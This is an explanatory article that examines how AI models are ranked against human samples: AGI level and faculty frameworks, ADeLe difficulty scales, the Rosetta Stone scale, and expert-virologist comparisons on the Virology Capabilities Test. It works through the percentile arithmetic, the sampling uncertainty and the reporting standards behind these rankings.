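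They also rate autonomy separately, from AI as a tool to AI as a fully independent agent, because a developer can choose to give a capable system little freedom. They predicted that full autonomy would probably require Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. Since then, some systems have worked alone on difficult tasks without reaching that level in general. Genewein and colleagues mention a case where AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, checked them and drafted the fixes. This was a specialised task, but it suggests that developers will give AI a lot of independence before it reaches a high general level.

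A general level can also hide a dangerous skill. A system that is Emerging on most tasks could be Expert at chemistry, and Morris and colleagues warn about a system that learns chemical engineering before it learns ethics. Results on particular tasks are therefore more useful for safety purposes than the overall level.

The levels do not appear to trigger safeguards in any company's safety rules or in any law, and Morris and colleagues do not require a safeguard at any level. They contrast their scale with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links dangerous capabilities to specific protections, and suggest that an AGI benchmark could include tests for those capabilities. But the levels have had some influence on safety research. The name "Exceptional AGI" comes from a 2025 paper on AGI safety by Shah and colleagues.

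### Ten faculties and a different group

In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a way to measure progress towards AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* divides thinking into ten faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting habits
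- problem solving
- social cognition

Problem solving and social cognition each draw on several of the other faculties. A system takes a range of private tests for each faculty, and a large sample of people takes the same tests with the same instructions and tools. The resulting "cognitive profile" gives the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty.

The sample is meant to represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, whether or not they have a particular skill. The researchers chose this group because many real-world tasks depend on knowledge that people acquire through formal education and only fully develop as adults. This group is easier to define than "skilled adults", but the two groups give very different percentiles for any skill that most people lack.

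Suppose that 50 people in a sample of 1,000 such adults can program. The table shows how some of them rank in each group.

| Person | Percentile among the 50 programmers | Percentile among all 1,000 adults |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth-best programmer | 90 | 99.5 |
| Tenth-best programmer | 80 | 99 |
| 25th-best programmer | 50 | 97.5 |
| Weakest programmer | 0 | 95 |

A system that matches the weakest programmer outperforms 95% of the sample. To reach the 90th percentile of all adults, a system only has to write a working program, because the person in 100th place can't program. A system that matches the tenth-best programmer is at the 99th percentile of the sample, but it is Competent, not Expert, on the scale of Morris and colleagues.

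The 2026 framework would not report a percentile for programming, because it divides coding among several faculties. Understanding code belongs to perception, writing it to generation, knowledge of coding to memory, and working out algorithms to problem solving. The same difficulty can still arise within a faculty such as memory, which also includes legal, medical and financial knowledge. Most adults know little about at least some of these subjects, so a system with only the knowledge in a few textbooks could reach a high percentile on such questions while scoring below most specialists.

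### Above the median on all ten

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* describes a system above the median on all ten faculties as able to match the cognitive capabilities of "at least 50% of the human sample". This is true of each faculty separately. Half of the sample has a worse memory than the system and half reasons less well, but these may not be the same people.

Take a system that is only just above the median on every faculty. If people's scores on the ten faculties are unrelated, the chance that a person is below the median on all of them is

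(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

In a sample of 1,000, that is about one person. Almost everyone else would beat the system on at least one faculty.

In reality, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Suppose that the scores are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of them) and that every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. For *n* faculties, the chance of being below the median on all of them is then exactly

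1/(*n* + 1),

which is 1/11 for ten faculties, or 9.1%.

To see why, give each person *n* + 1 independent random numbers from the same bell curve, called Z₀, Z₁ and so on up to Zₙ. Let the person's score on faculty *i* be

(Zᵢ − Z₀)/√2.

Each score has a median of zero. Half of its variance comes from Z₀, which all of the person's scores share, so any two scores have a correlation of 0.5. The person is below the median on every faculty when Z₀ is larger than all the other numbers. Each of the *n* + 1 numbers is equally likely to be the largest, so the probability of this is 1/(*n* + 1).

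The next table extends the calculation to higher percentiles. It gives the share of people who score below the system on all ten faculties.

| System's percentile on each faculty | Scores unrelated | Every correlation 0.5 | Same ranking on every faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.1% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 90th | 34.9% | 59.7% | 90% |
| 99th | 90.4% | 93.3% | 99% |

The claim about 50% of the sample is literally true of the same people across all faculties only in the last column, where everyone ranks the same on every faculty. It would also be reasonable if it referred to people's average scores, but the profile does not use averages. In the bell-curve model, a system at the median on every faculty has a higher average than half of the sample.

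The researchers write that a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties can match "almost anyone" in the sample. This wording is much more accurate. Even if the scores are unrelated, 90.4% of people are below the system on all ten faculties. The share can't be less than 90%, because at most 1% of people beat the system on any given faculty. Still, "99th percentile" could be read as meaning that one person in 100 can beat the system at something, while the table implies that about one in ten or one in 15 can.

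About one person in 100 reaches the 99th percentile on any single faculty. If scores on different faculties have correlations of 0.5, only about one in 1,200 would have an average score as high as the same system's. Roughly one in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on every faculty, so a sample of 1,000 people would probably not include anyone who did.

### Weaknesses that most people share

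The framework treats a result below the median on even one faculty as a sign of "significant cognitive weaknesses". By the same calculation, if scores on the ten faculties have correlations of 0.5, ten people in 11 would fall below the median on at least one and so have a weakness by this standard. If the scores are unrelated, 1,023 out of 1,024 would.

The forum post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks* makes a similar complaint about definitions of AGI in general. It argues that people are the standard examples of general intelligence, so a definition should include at least the average person. One reply is that people can work around their weak points by choosing suitable jobs and asking others for help, while a company might use the same AI system for everything, so a weakness in planning or social understanding could matter in many places at once. This is a good reason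 to look at every faculty, but not to set the pass mark at the median. A lower cut-off, such as the 20th percentile on each faculty, would also reveal serious weaknesses and would exclude far fewer people.

### Samples, noise and missing tests

The researchers caution that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability, so they would want further checks before drawing conclusions from a result at the 99th percentile on every faculty. They considered comparing systems with the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to quantify.

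The 99th percentile is also uncertain, though less so. In a sample of 1,000, it depends on the ten best results. If the tenth-best score is the cut score, between about 0.5% and 1.7% of the population will reach it in 95% of samples. Estimating the 99th percentile requires a much larger sample than estimating the median. A separate comparison with a small group such as programmers would also require a much larger sample.

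The results are also uncertain because the tests may be too narrow or may measure something other than the intended faculty, as when a system with internet access looks up the answers to a memory test. AI systems can also give very different answers to the same question on different tries. This noise matters more when a system has to pass ten tests instead of one. Suppose a system is slightly above the median on every faculty and each test has an 80% chance of showing it. If the errors are unrelated, the system has only an 11% chance of appearing above the median on all ten.

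Many of the tests the framework needs did not exist when the researchers published it. They found large gaps in the tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Many good tests for other faculties were public, so models might have seen the answers. When Google announced *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, it launched a Kaggle contest to create new tests. The researchers also stress that a cognitive profile can't replace testing a system on the work it will do.

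### A profile or a single score

The best argument for a profile is that it doesn't reduce a system to one number. Shane Legg, who helped develop both the levels and the framework, made this case in the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). He said that AI can be superhuman at some things and weak at others, and that people who don't know which is which will misjudge both its uses and its risks.

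The arithmetic above is not an objection to reporting a separate percentile for each faculty. Ten separate percentiles can show that a system has a good memory and poor social skills, even if the reader doesn't know how many people it beats on everything. The arithmetic becomes a problem when someone summarises the profile as "better than 50% of people". Each faculty's percentile is also a summary, since the researchers have to combine the results of many tests. A single percentile for perception would hide the fact that a system recognises objects better than anyone but is poor at counting them.

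In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use a single score. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Like the Google DeepMind researchers, they divide intelligence into ten parts, but they take theirs from a leading theory of human intelligence and the tests psychologists have developed from it. Each part is worth 10% of the total, and a system that solves all the tasks scores 100% and counts as AGI.

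In 2025 they gave GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%. These are shares of the available points, not percentiles, so GPT-5's score doesn't mean it outperformed 57% of adults. The total also combines very different results. GPT-5 got the full 10% each for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for storing new long-term memories. A system could score 90% and still have no ability in one of the ten parts.

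In Popham's terms, this is mostly a criterion-referenced definition, because it compares a system with a described set of abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues use the well-educated adult as a guide for choosing the abilities, and don't need a sample of such adults to calculate a score. They also leave out specialised job skills, which avoids the problem of ranking programmers among people who can't program.

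A typical well-educated adult may not score 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues include abilities that such people frequently have, and say they do not want to combine the best abilities of many people into a superhuman standard. But few people may have all the abilities on a list, even if each one is common. For example, if ten abilities are unrelated and 90% of well-educated adults have any given one, only about 35% have all ten. The actual list is much longer, which would lower the share, although correlations between the abilities would raise it.

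### Legg's "minimal AGI"

Legg uses the term "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". A lower bar would include agents that fail at things we expect of people, and a much higher one would exclude many people. Above minimal AGI, Legg places "full AGI", which can do everything human minds can, including the work of great scientists and composers.

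Morris and colleagues suggest that their Competent level is probably the closest match for Legg's earlier definition of AGI. But the two can require quite different things. Most people can't program, so a minimal AGI by Legg's definition wouldn't need to either, whereas a Competent system would have to match the median programmer on a programming task.

Legg's test has two stages. The system first attempts a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which the testers know how well people typically do. If it fails any of them, it isn't a minimal AGI. If it passes them all, a team gets a month or two to look for another mental task that people can typically do and the system can't. The team may examine the system's inner workings, and finding one such task also rules the system out. If the team finds none, Legg would accept the system as AGI for most practical purposes.

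This rule is much stricter than "most tasks", and perhaps few people would pass the first stage. If there are 1,000 tasks, 99.9% of people can do each one, and their failures are unrelated, only 37% of people can do all 1,000. But Legg's aim is to find out whether an AI still fails in ways that would be surprising in a person, so it makes sense to keep looking for failures, even if many people would not meet the standard.

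Google DeepMind has continued to use more than one definition. In September 2026 it launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays and debate on AGI, with Legg as one of its three directors. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. This definition sounds closer to Legg's full AGI than to minimal AGI, and includes no percentile. Legg told the *Financial Times* at the time that it was too early to declare AGI had been achieved.

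## Difficulty levels defined by shares of the world population

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework compares AI models only with educated adults. Romero and colleagues instead compare them with the whole world population, using ADeLe, a method that some of them helped to develop. ADeLe gives each test question a difficulty level, and about ten times as many people are supposed to succeed at each level as at the next one up. When the researchers tested this ratio in 2026, they found that it ranged from close to 1 to about 32, depending on the skill.

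### Eighteen scales of demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) introduced ADeLe, which rates each question from 0 to 5 on 18 scales. Eleven cover mental abilities such as attention, comprehension and logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are volume (how long the task would take a competent person) and atypicality (how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks or online).

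Written guides describe every level. In the formal sciences, for example, basic arithmetic is level 1, knowing what an algorithm is counts as level 3, and homological algebra is level 5. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks according to these guides. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences.

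The ratings help predict which questions a model will get right. The ADeLe Team reports that if GPT-4o answers one new question correctly and another incorrectly, the method gives the first a higher chance of success 88% of the time. The ratings also help explain conflicting results. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on a more demanding one. Neither use depends on how many people could answer the questions, which matters only when someone uses the levels to compare a model with people.

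### What level 3 is supposed to mean

The ratio of ten began with the knowledge scales, where levels 1 to 5 roughly match elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. Zhou and colleagues estimated that about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) could answer a question at level *l*, based on statistics on how many people reach each stage and on how specialised the subjects become. They then adopted this as a rule of thumb for all the scales, which puts level 3 at 1 in 100.

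They also give a definition based on samples. A question's level is the smallest *l* for which at least 95% of samples of 10^*l* people would include someone who answers correctly. (They write "highest", but a larger sample is always more likely to include such a person.) If a share *p* of people can answer, the chance that at least one of *n* people does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

This reaches 95% in samples of 1,000 when *p* is 0.3% and in samples of 100 when *p* is about 3%. Level 3 therefore runs from about 1 in 330 to 1 in 34, with 1 in 100 near the middle.

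Romero and colleagues use a simpler formula:

*L* = −log_B(*p*), or equivalently *p* = *B*^(−*L*),

where *L* is the level, *p* is the share of the world population that would answer correctly, and *B* is the ratio between levels. If *B* is 10, everyone succeeds at level 0, one person in 10 at level 1, and one in 1,000 at level 3. This is a full level stricter than the original rule of thumb, so even the nominal fraction depends on which paper a reader consults. Both versions have a ratio of ten, however, and the ratio is what Romero and colleagues tested.

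The written guides give some reason to doubt the rule. On the volume scale, level 2 covers tasks of one to ten minutes, level 3 covers ten to 100 minutes, and level 4 covers 100 to 1,000. Tasks take ten times as long at each level, but that doesn't mean a tenth as many people could finish them. Level 2 of everyday knowledge is what "most adults in a society" know, such as how to use basic kitchen tools, yet under either version of the rule, at most about one person in ten should know it.

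### From test-takers to everyone alive

Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world population. Romero and colleagues instead collected published results from five sources and used only questions that people can answer without a picture.

| Source | People tested | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA, an international school test (2009) | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
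| TIMSS, another school test (2003 and 2011) | Pupils aged about 9–10 and 13–14 | 300 |
| ICAR, a free reasoning test | Mostly students; about 75% of the original sample lived in the US | 25 |
| UK Biobank, a health study | 168,415 adults aged 40–69 | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench, a test set for language models | 189 US and UK residents | 401 |

The researchers then asked five language models to extrapolate from each sample to the world. For example, 19% of students correctly answered a PISA question that required working out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The researchers gave the models the question, the 19% figure and a description of the students, and asked for the chance that a random person in 2025 would succeed. They told the models to consider factors including schooling, forgetting, health and ageing. They worded each request in 27 ways.

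The world population includes babies and people with dementia, so even the easiest question can't have a success rate of 100%.

To find *B* for a scale, they kept the questions rated at least as high on that scale as on any other. They averaged the logarithm of the estimated difficulty at each level and fitted a straight line to the averages. *B* is 10^*m*, where *m* is the slope of the line. A slope of 1 gives the intended ratio of ten, and a slope of 0 would mean that questions at higher levels are no harder for people.

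### The fitted ratios

The table shows the results and what they imply for level 3.

| Scale | Ratio *B* | Level 3, from the ratio alone | Level 3, from the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Volume | 32 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 9,200 |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 7,200 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 950 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 830 |
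| Forming concepts | 3.2 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 59 |
| Atypicality | 3.0 | 1 in 27 | 1 in 9,500 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 49 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 43 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 180 |

The third column is *B*^(−3), which assumes that everyone succeeds at level 0. On that assumption, level 3 is about 250 times rarer for volume than for knowledge.

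However, the fitted lines don't start from a success rate of 100%. The knowledge line, extended down to level 0, already puts success at about one person in six. Including that starting point gives the last column, where level 3 for knowledge and metacognition is close to the intended 1 in 1,000. (In part of their analysis, Romero and colleagues add half a level to every estimated difficulty. If the lines include this, every share in the last column is about three times larger, but so is the intended one.)

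Even so, the knowledge levels are too close together. By the fitted line, about one person in 32 succeeds at level 1, instead of one in 10, and one in 21,000 at level 5, instead of one in 100,000. The comprehension levels are much closer together still, going from one in 17 at level 1 to one in 110 at level 5.

These differences change how impressive a model looks, even though its answers are the same. Llama's score of 4.3 in the natural sciences should mean that it has an even chance of answering questions that one person in 20,000 can answer. That figure becomes one in 1,100 with the fitted ratio for knowledge, or one in 6,800 with the whole line.

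### How good are the estimates?

Romero and colleagues checked the language models by asking them to predict the results of the whole sample from those of a subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country. The predictions were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR and 12 to 16 on TIMSS.

A useful baseline is to assume, without adjustment, that the whole sample does as well as the subgroup. This gives an average error of 6.8 points on ICAR, so the models helped there. On TIMSS, the baseline error is 12.9 points, and only two of the five models did better, with 12.1 and 12.4. The baseline also ranked the questions by difficulty more accurately, with a correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for the models.

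Predicting the whole world's results is also harder than this check, in which each subgroup was part of the sample that the model had to predict. The original ICAR sample was mostly American students. In TIMSS, Romero and colleagues found that the models' predictions correlated at about 0.59 with actual results in a group of countries that includes the United States, England and Australia, but at 0.02 in a group that includes Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. They argue that the method is systematically unreliable, because it gets worse as cultural distance increases. Most people live outside the English-speaking countries, so this is a serious weakness in an estimate for the world.

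The errors are also too large to test the higher levels. Shares of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 are a whole level apart but differ by only 0.9 percentage points, so a model could be wrong by that much on every hard question and still have an excellent average error. Small samples can't test these levels either. If one person in 1,000 can answer a question, a group of 189 people will probably include nobody who can.

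The language models' estimates also differ from one another. On TIMSS questions, DeepSeek's estimates for the world population differed from the pupils' actual results by 9 percentage points on average, while those of the other four models differed by 43 to 45. The world population may well do worse than pupils who are still studying the subject, so a large difference isn't necessarily an error. But the estimates can't all be accurate, and the choice of model could change *B* considerably.

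Finally, each line has at most five points, one for each level, and some of those points rest on few questions. For social understanding, the slope was negative, as if people found harder questions easier. Romero and colleagues put this down to a shortage of questions at levels 3 and 4. The line also fits poorly for atypicality, where it explains only 12% of the variation between the averages, and for comprehension, where it explains 43%. More questions would help, but even the full ADeLe collection has gaps. At one level of verbal expression, the ADeLe Team had only one question to use.

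The evidence is therefore strong enough to doubt that one ratio fits all 18 scales, but too weak to replace ten with exact numbers.

### What to do with the flat scales

Romero and colleagues call the scales with a ratio near 1 "invariant". They suggest moving some existing levels down and finding harder questions for new levels 4 and 5. For volume and attention, they suggest moving some levels up and filling the gaps.

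This is better than putting each scale's own ratio into the formula, which would place a question that one person in 1,000 can answer at level 2 for volume and level 15 for comprehension. Levels can be compared across scales only if every scale uses the same ratio. With a ratio of ten, and ignoring the lines' starting points, the current level 3 would become 4.5 for volume, 2.1 for knowledge and 0.6 for comprehension.

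They see no need to change the scales whose ratios are between 3 and 10, and describe knowledge and metacognition as well calibrated. This is generous, because with a ratio of 5.1, the share of people who succeed falls by a factor of about 670 between levels 1 and 5, instead of 10,000.

The low ratios may also come partly from which questions the tests include. PISA's designers, for example, have little reason to include questions that almost no 15-year-old can answer. If they drop the hardest comprehension questions, the ones that remain at level 4 will be unusually easy for that level, and the line will look flatter than it should. Adding harder questions would show how much of the flatness comes from leaving them out.

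For volume, the straight line itself may be the problem. Romero and colleagues attribute the steep ratio to language models' difficulty with long texts, but *B* is supposed to describe people. A more likely explanation is that long tasks give people more chances to make a mistake. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time would complete ten steps without error 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Each tenfold increase in length reduces success by a much larger factor than the last, so no single ratio would describe the scale.

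### Human groups on the "Rosetta Stone" scale

Other researchers have placed people and AI models on one scale without estimating shares of the world population. In late 2025, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind published the "Rosetta Stone", a method that uses models' benchmark scores to put models and benchmarks on a common scale. In 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to that scale by treating each group as another model.

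| Group | Position | Scores behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Three general-knowledge and science tests, two of them taken by online workers |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Four tests, including one that a single PhD student took |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Two scores on one science test, and one estimate |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Problems solved across several teams, and a rate of agreement between experts |
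| Top performer | 4.53 | A top player of a geography test, and a three-time IMO gold medallist |

These labels don't correspond to fractions of any population. "Domain expert" is based on scores from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. On GPQA Diamond, people who had or were studying for PhDs in the relevant fields scored 81.2%, while PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7%. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" estimated the MMLU figure of 89.8% rather than measuring it in a group of experts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same position as "domain expert", 2.54, but with so little data, the match is weak evidence of how the model compares with experts in general.

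The order of the groups also depends on which benchmarks the scale includes. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab left out eight of 38, mostly tests of common sense or visual puzzles that are easy for people but have been hard for AI models. With all 38, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts. The scale measures difficulty for AI, so people who took only the common-sense tests got a lot of credit for them, while experts had mostly taken science tests. Leaving out the eight is reasonable for comparing technical skills, but the sensible order of the groups partly results from that choice.

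The ADeLe Team objects that positions on a scale of this kind change as researchers add models and benchmarks. The human groups' positions could therefore change even if nobody tested more people. ADeLe's written levels don't have this problem, although the shares of people attached to them are uncertain.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab forecasts that AI models will reach the top-performer level in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. That range looks too narrow because the target is based on only two scores. One of them, the medallist's 90% in mathematics, was for questions of all difficulties, but in the scale it is used as a score on the hardest ones.

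## Models ranked against panels of expert virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), published in 2025, compares AI models with individual specialists, whereas the Rosetta Stone scale compares them with a single "domain expert" level. Researchers mainly from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, developed the test and reported that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. AI companies now use the test as evidence of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The meaning of the 94% figure depends on how many experts took part, who they were and which questions they answered.

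### One expert at a time

The VCT has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, many of them with images. PhD-level virologists wrote and checked the questions, which are meant to be hard to answer by searching the web. The Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* gives average scores of 43.8% for o3 and 22.1% for the experts. "Expert" is a fairly broad term here, since the human testers either had a PhD in virology or were working towards one, according to the technology news site eWeek.

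Experts answered questions from their own specialties. Each expert's score was compared with o3's score on the same questions, and o3 outscored 94% of the experts. This differs from an ordinary percentile rank because there is no single list of scores, and therefore no cut score. Suppose a panel has two virologists, one who gets 30% on a fairly easy set of questions and one who gets 20% on a harder set of the same size. A model that gets 50% on the first set and 15% on the second has beaten half of the panel. But its average is 32.5%, higher than either expert's score, so a ranking by average would put it ahead of the whole panel.

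Matching questions to the experts' specialties makes the comparison harder for the model, because most specialists would presumably do worse outside their own field. It is also the right comparison if the worry is that a model could replace a specialist's advice.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the recommended format, in which each question lists four to ten statements and an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect ones. With five statements per question, someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time will get 22% of the questions right, while someone who is right 85% of the time will get 44%. A modest advantage on individual statements can therefore double the score. Justen (2025), in *Llms outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, found that o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists on the questions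 without images. With partial credit, that ratio would probably be smaller, but the share of experts beaten might hardly change.

The format can also hide differences between models. OpenAI's report on o3 used an easier version with one correct choice per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% in the harder format. The experts also took the harder format, so their 22.1% isn't comparable with the 59%.

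### Nine experts out of ten

The experts on a panel are a sample of a larger group, so the share of them that a model beats is only an estimate of the share it would beat in the whole group. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval is one way to measure the uncertainty. It contains all the true shares that are reasonably compatible with the result.

Suppose that a model beats nine experts out of ten, and that the ten are a random sample. Let *p* be the share of all experts that the model would beat. At 95% confidence, the lower limit is the value of *p* at which the model would beat nine or more experts only 2.5% of the time:

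10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰ = 0.025.

This gives 55.5%. The upper limit is the value at which the model would beat nine or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

1 − *p*¹⁰ = 0.025.

The interval's upper limit is 99.7%. The model could be anywhere from slightly better than the median expert to better than nearly all of them. The interval is "exact" because it uses binomial probabilities directly. A common approximation based on the bell curve would give 71% to 109%, an impossible upper limit because no model can beat more than 100% of experts.

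The Center for AI Safety reports the 94% figure for o3 without saying how many experts the model was compared with. The figure could be 16 out of 17, 34 out of 36 or 94 out of 100, and these results would support different conclusions.

| Experts beaten | Share of the panel | 95% interval for all such experts |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 55.5% to 99.7% |
| 16 of 17 | 94% | 71.3% to 99.9% |
| 34 of 36 | 94% | 81.3% to 99.3% |
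| 94 of 100 | 94% | 87.4% to 97.8% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69.2% to 100% |
| 36 of 36 | 100% | 90.3% to 100% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 96.4% to 100% |

Beating 94% of a panel of 36 virologists would be good evidence that a model is better than 80% of all virologists. But it would not be enough to show that the model is in the top 10%, because a model that beats only 82% of all virologists could plausibly get the same result.

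### The 100th percentile

By 2026 some models had beaten everyone on the panel. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April and put it at the "100th percentile" of experts on the VCT, with a score of 52.0%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had been the first to reach that rank. SecureBio uses the rank to mean that a model outperformed all the experts who took the test, not all virologists. Showing with the same confidence that a model is above the 95th percentile of all experts would require it to beat 72 of them without a loss. For the 99th percentile, it would have to beat 368 without a loss.

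Once a model has outscored the whole panel, its successors can't rank higher, so only the raw scores show further progress. In September 2026, Anthropic reported 58% for its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. Two months later, Reflection AI published results for its Beam model and 12 other open models on the image-free part of a revised VCT.

| Model | Version of the test | Model's score | Experts' average |
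|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | All 322 questions | 43.8% | 22.1% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | All 322 questions | 52.0% | 22.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's updated version, with images | 58% | 22.1% |
| Beam | 107 questions without images | 52.0% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 107 questions without images | 56.4% | 21.1% |

These scores don't reliably rank the models, because the questions and settings differ. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic did not consider the changes meaningful. All the models in the table are much further from the experts' average than from one another.

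The median expert has also become too low a threshold to separate current models on some related tests. On SecureBio's test about human pathogens, experts answered questions matched to their fields, and a score of 31% is above their median. All 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison scored between 48.3% and 61%.

SecureBio's harder test, World Class Biology, has 96 questions that require knowledge only a handful of specialists have. The PhD-level biologists who took it averaged below 14%. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, and SecureBio again put it at the 100th percentile, although it did not outperform one expert, who had answered only two questions.

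### Luck and volunteers

An expert who answers two questions, each marked right or wrong, can score only 0%, 50% or 100%. Chance affects scores less on larger sets, but still quite a lot. Suppose a model has a 44% chance of getting any question right and every expert has a 22% chance. If the model and an expert each answer the same 20 questions once, and their errors are unrelated, the model will score higher only about 91% of the time and will tie or lose the rest. The few experts who beat o3 may therefore have been better than the model or just luckier.

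The choice of questions also affects a model's average. SecureBio reports a score of 52.0% plus or minus 0.3 points for GPT-5.5, based on at least ten runs through the test. That margin is too small to include the effect of question choice. If the 322 questions are a random sample of those virologists might have written, this effect adds a margin of up to about 5.5 points at 95% confidence, or up to about 9.5 points for the 107 questions without images. These margins make the order of the leading models uncertain, but they are much smaller than the gap between the models and the experts.

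Refusals cause a similar problem on the model's side. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of SecureBio's questions on human pathogens, and scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the remainder. The questions it answered may have been easier than those it refused, so a percentile based only on them could be too high. Counting every refusal as a wrong answer can make the percentile too low, because the model may refuse questions it could answer correctly.

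The binomial interval does not account for who agrees to join a panel. Suppose the best tenth of virologists are too busy to take part, and all of them would beat the model. A model that beats 94% of the panel then beats only 85% of all virologists. If instead only the better half volunteer, and the model would beat everyone in the other half, it beats 97% of all virologists. Recruiting a larger panel in the same way would not correct either error.

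### What developers should report

These problems are common in comparisons between people and AI. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and others, which found that studies often used small samples, recruited whoever was easy to reach, gave people and models different questions, or reported no measure of uncertainty. The VCT comparison avoids the problem of different questions by judging o3 on the questions each expert answered. Comparing a model's score on the whole test with the experts' average of 22.1% still has this problem, because each expert answered only part of the test.

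McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew on the same review when they proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. If a report compares a model with people, the standard requires it to include at least:

- the number of participants, their qualifications and, for experts, their fields
- a summary of their scores
- the time they had and the resources they could use

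For full credit, the report must also explain how the developer or tester recruited the participants and motivated them to do well. It must give the uncertainty in the participants' scores and disclose any differences between their test and the model's, such as experts answering only questions in their own field.

STREAM doesn't set a minimum number of participants, because it is a standard for assessing the quality of the reporting, not of the test. McCaslin and colleagues do say that the sample must be adequate, and that researchers should ideally choose its size with a power calculation, which estimates how likely a study is to detect a real difference. For example, if a model beats 90% of experts, a panel of ten has a 74% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the model is above the median, and a panel of 20 has a 99% chance.

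A report can follow the STREAM standard and still have a panel too small for a precise percentile. One of STREAM's sample texts describes 15 experts, with their degrees, years of experience and method of recruitment. If a model beat 14 of them, readers could work out from the reported numbers that it could be anywhere from the 68th percentile to above the 99th.

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to check three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for the VCT, but Google gave none for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores to Google's six biology and chemistry results, the model was ahead on three and possibly level on the others. The comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder format of the VCT than Gemini had.

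### What happens when a model passes

None of those three reports specified concrete results that would have overturned its conclusions about risk. Readers could see that a model had outscored the experts, but they couldn't tell whether the developer would have acted differently if the model had scored lower than them.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 is more specific about what counts as a strong result. A VCT score is "notable" if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%, which Mythos 5.1 more than doubled. For another test, on predicting and designing RNA sequences, the benchmarks are the 75th percentile of 57 human participants and the best participant's score. Dyno Therapeutics, which runs the test, has drawn the participants since 2018 from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology.

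These benchmarks are also less exact than they sound. If the 57 are a random sample of that elite group, their 75th percentile could be anywhere from about the 62nd to the 84th percentile of the whole group, and the best participant anywhere from the 94th to almost the 100th. Some of the scores may be years old, like those on the Kaggle leaderboards.

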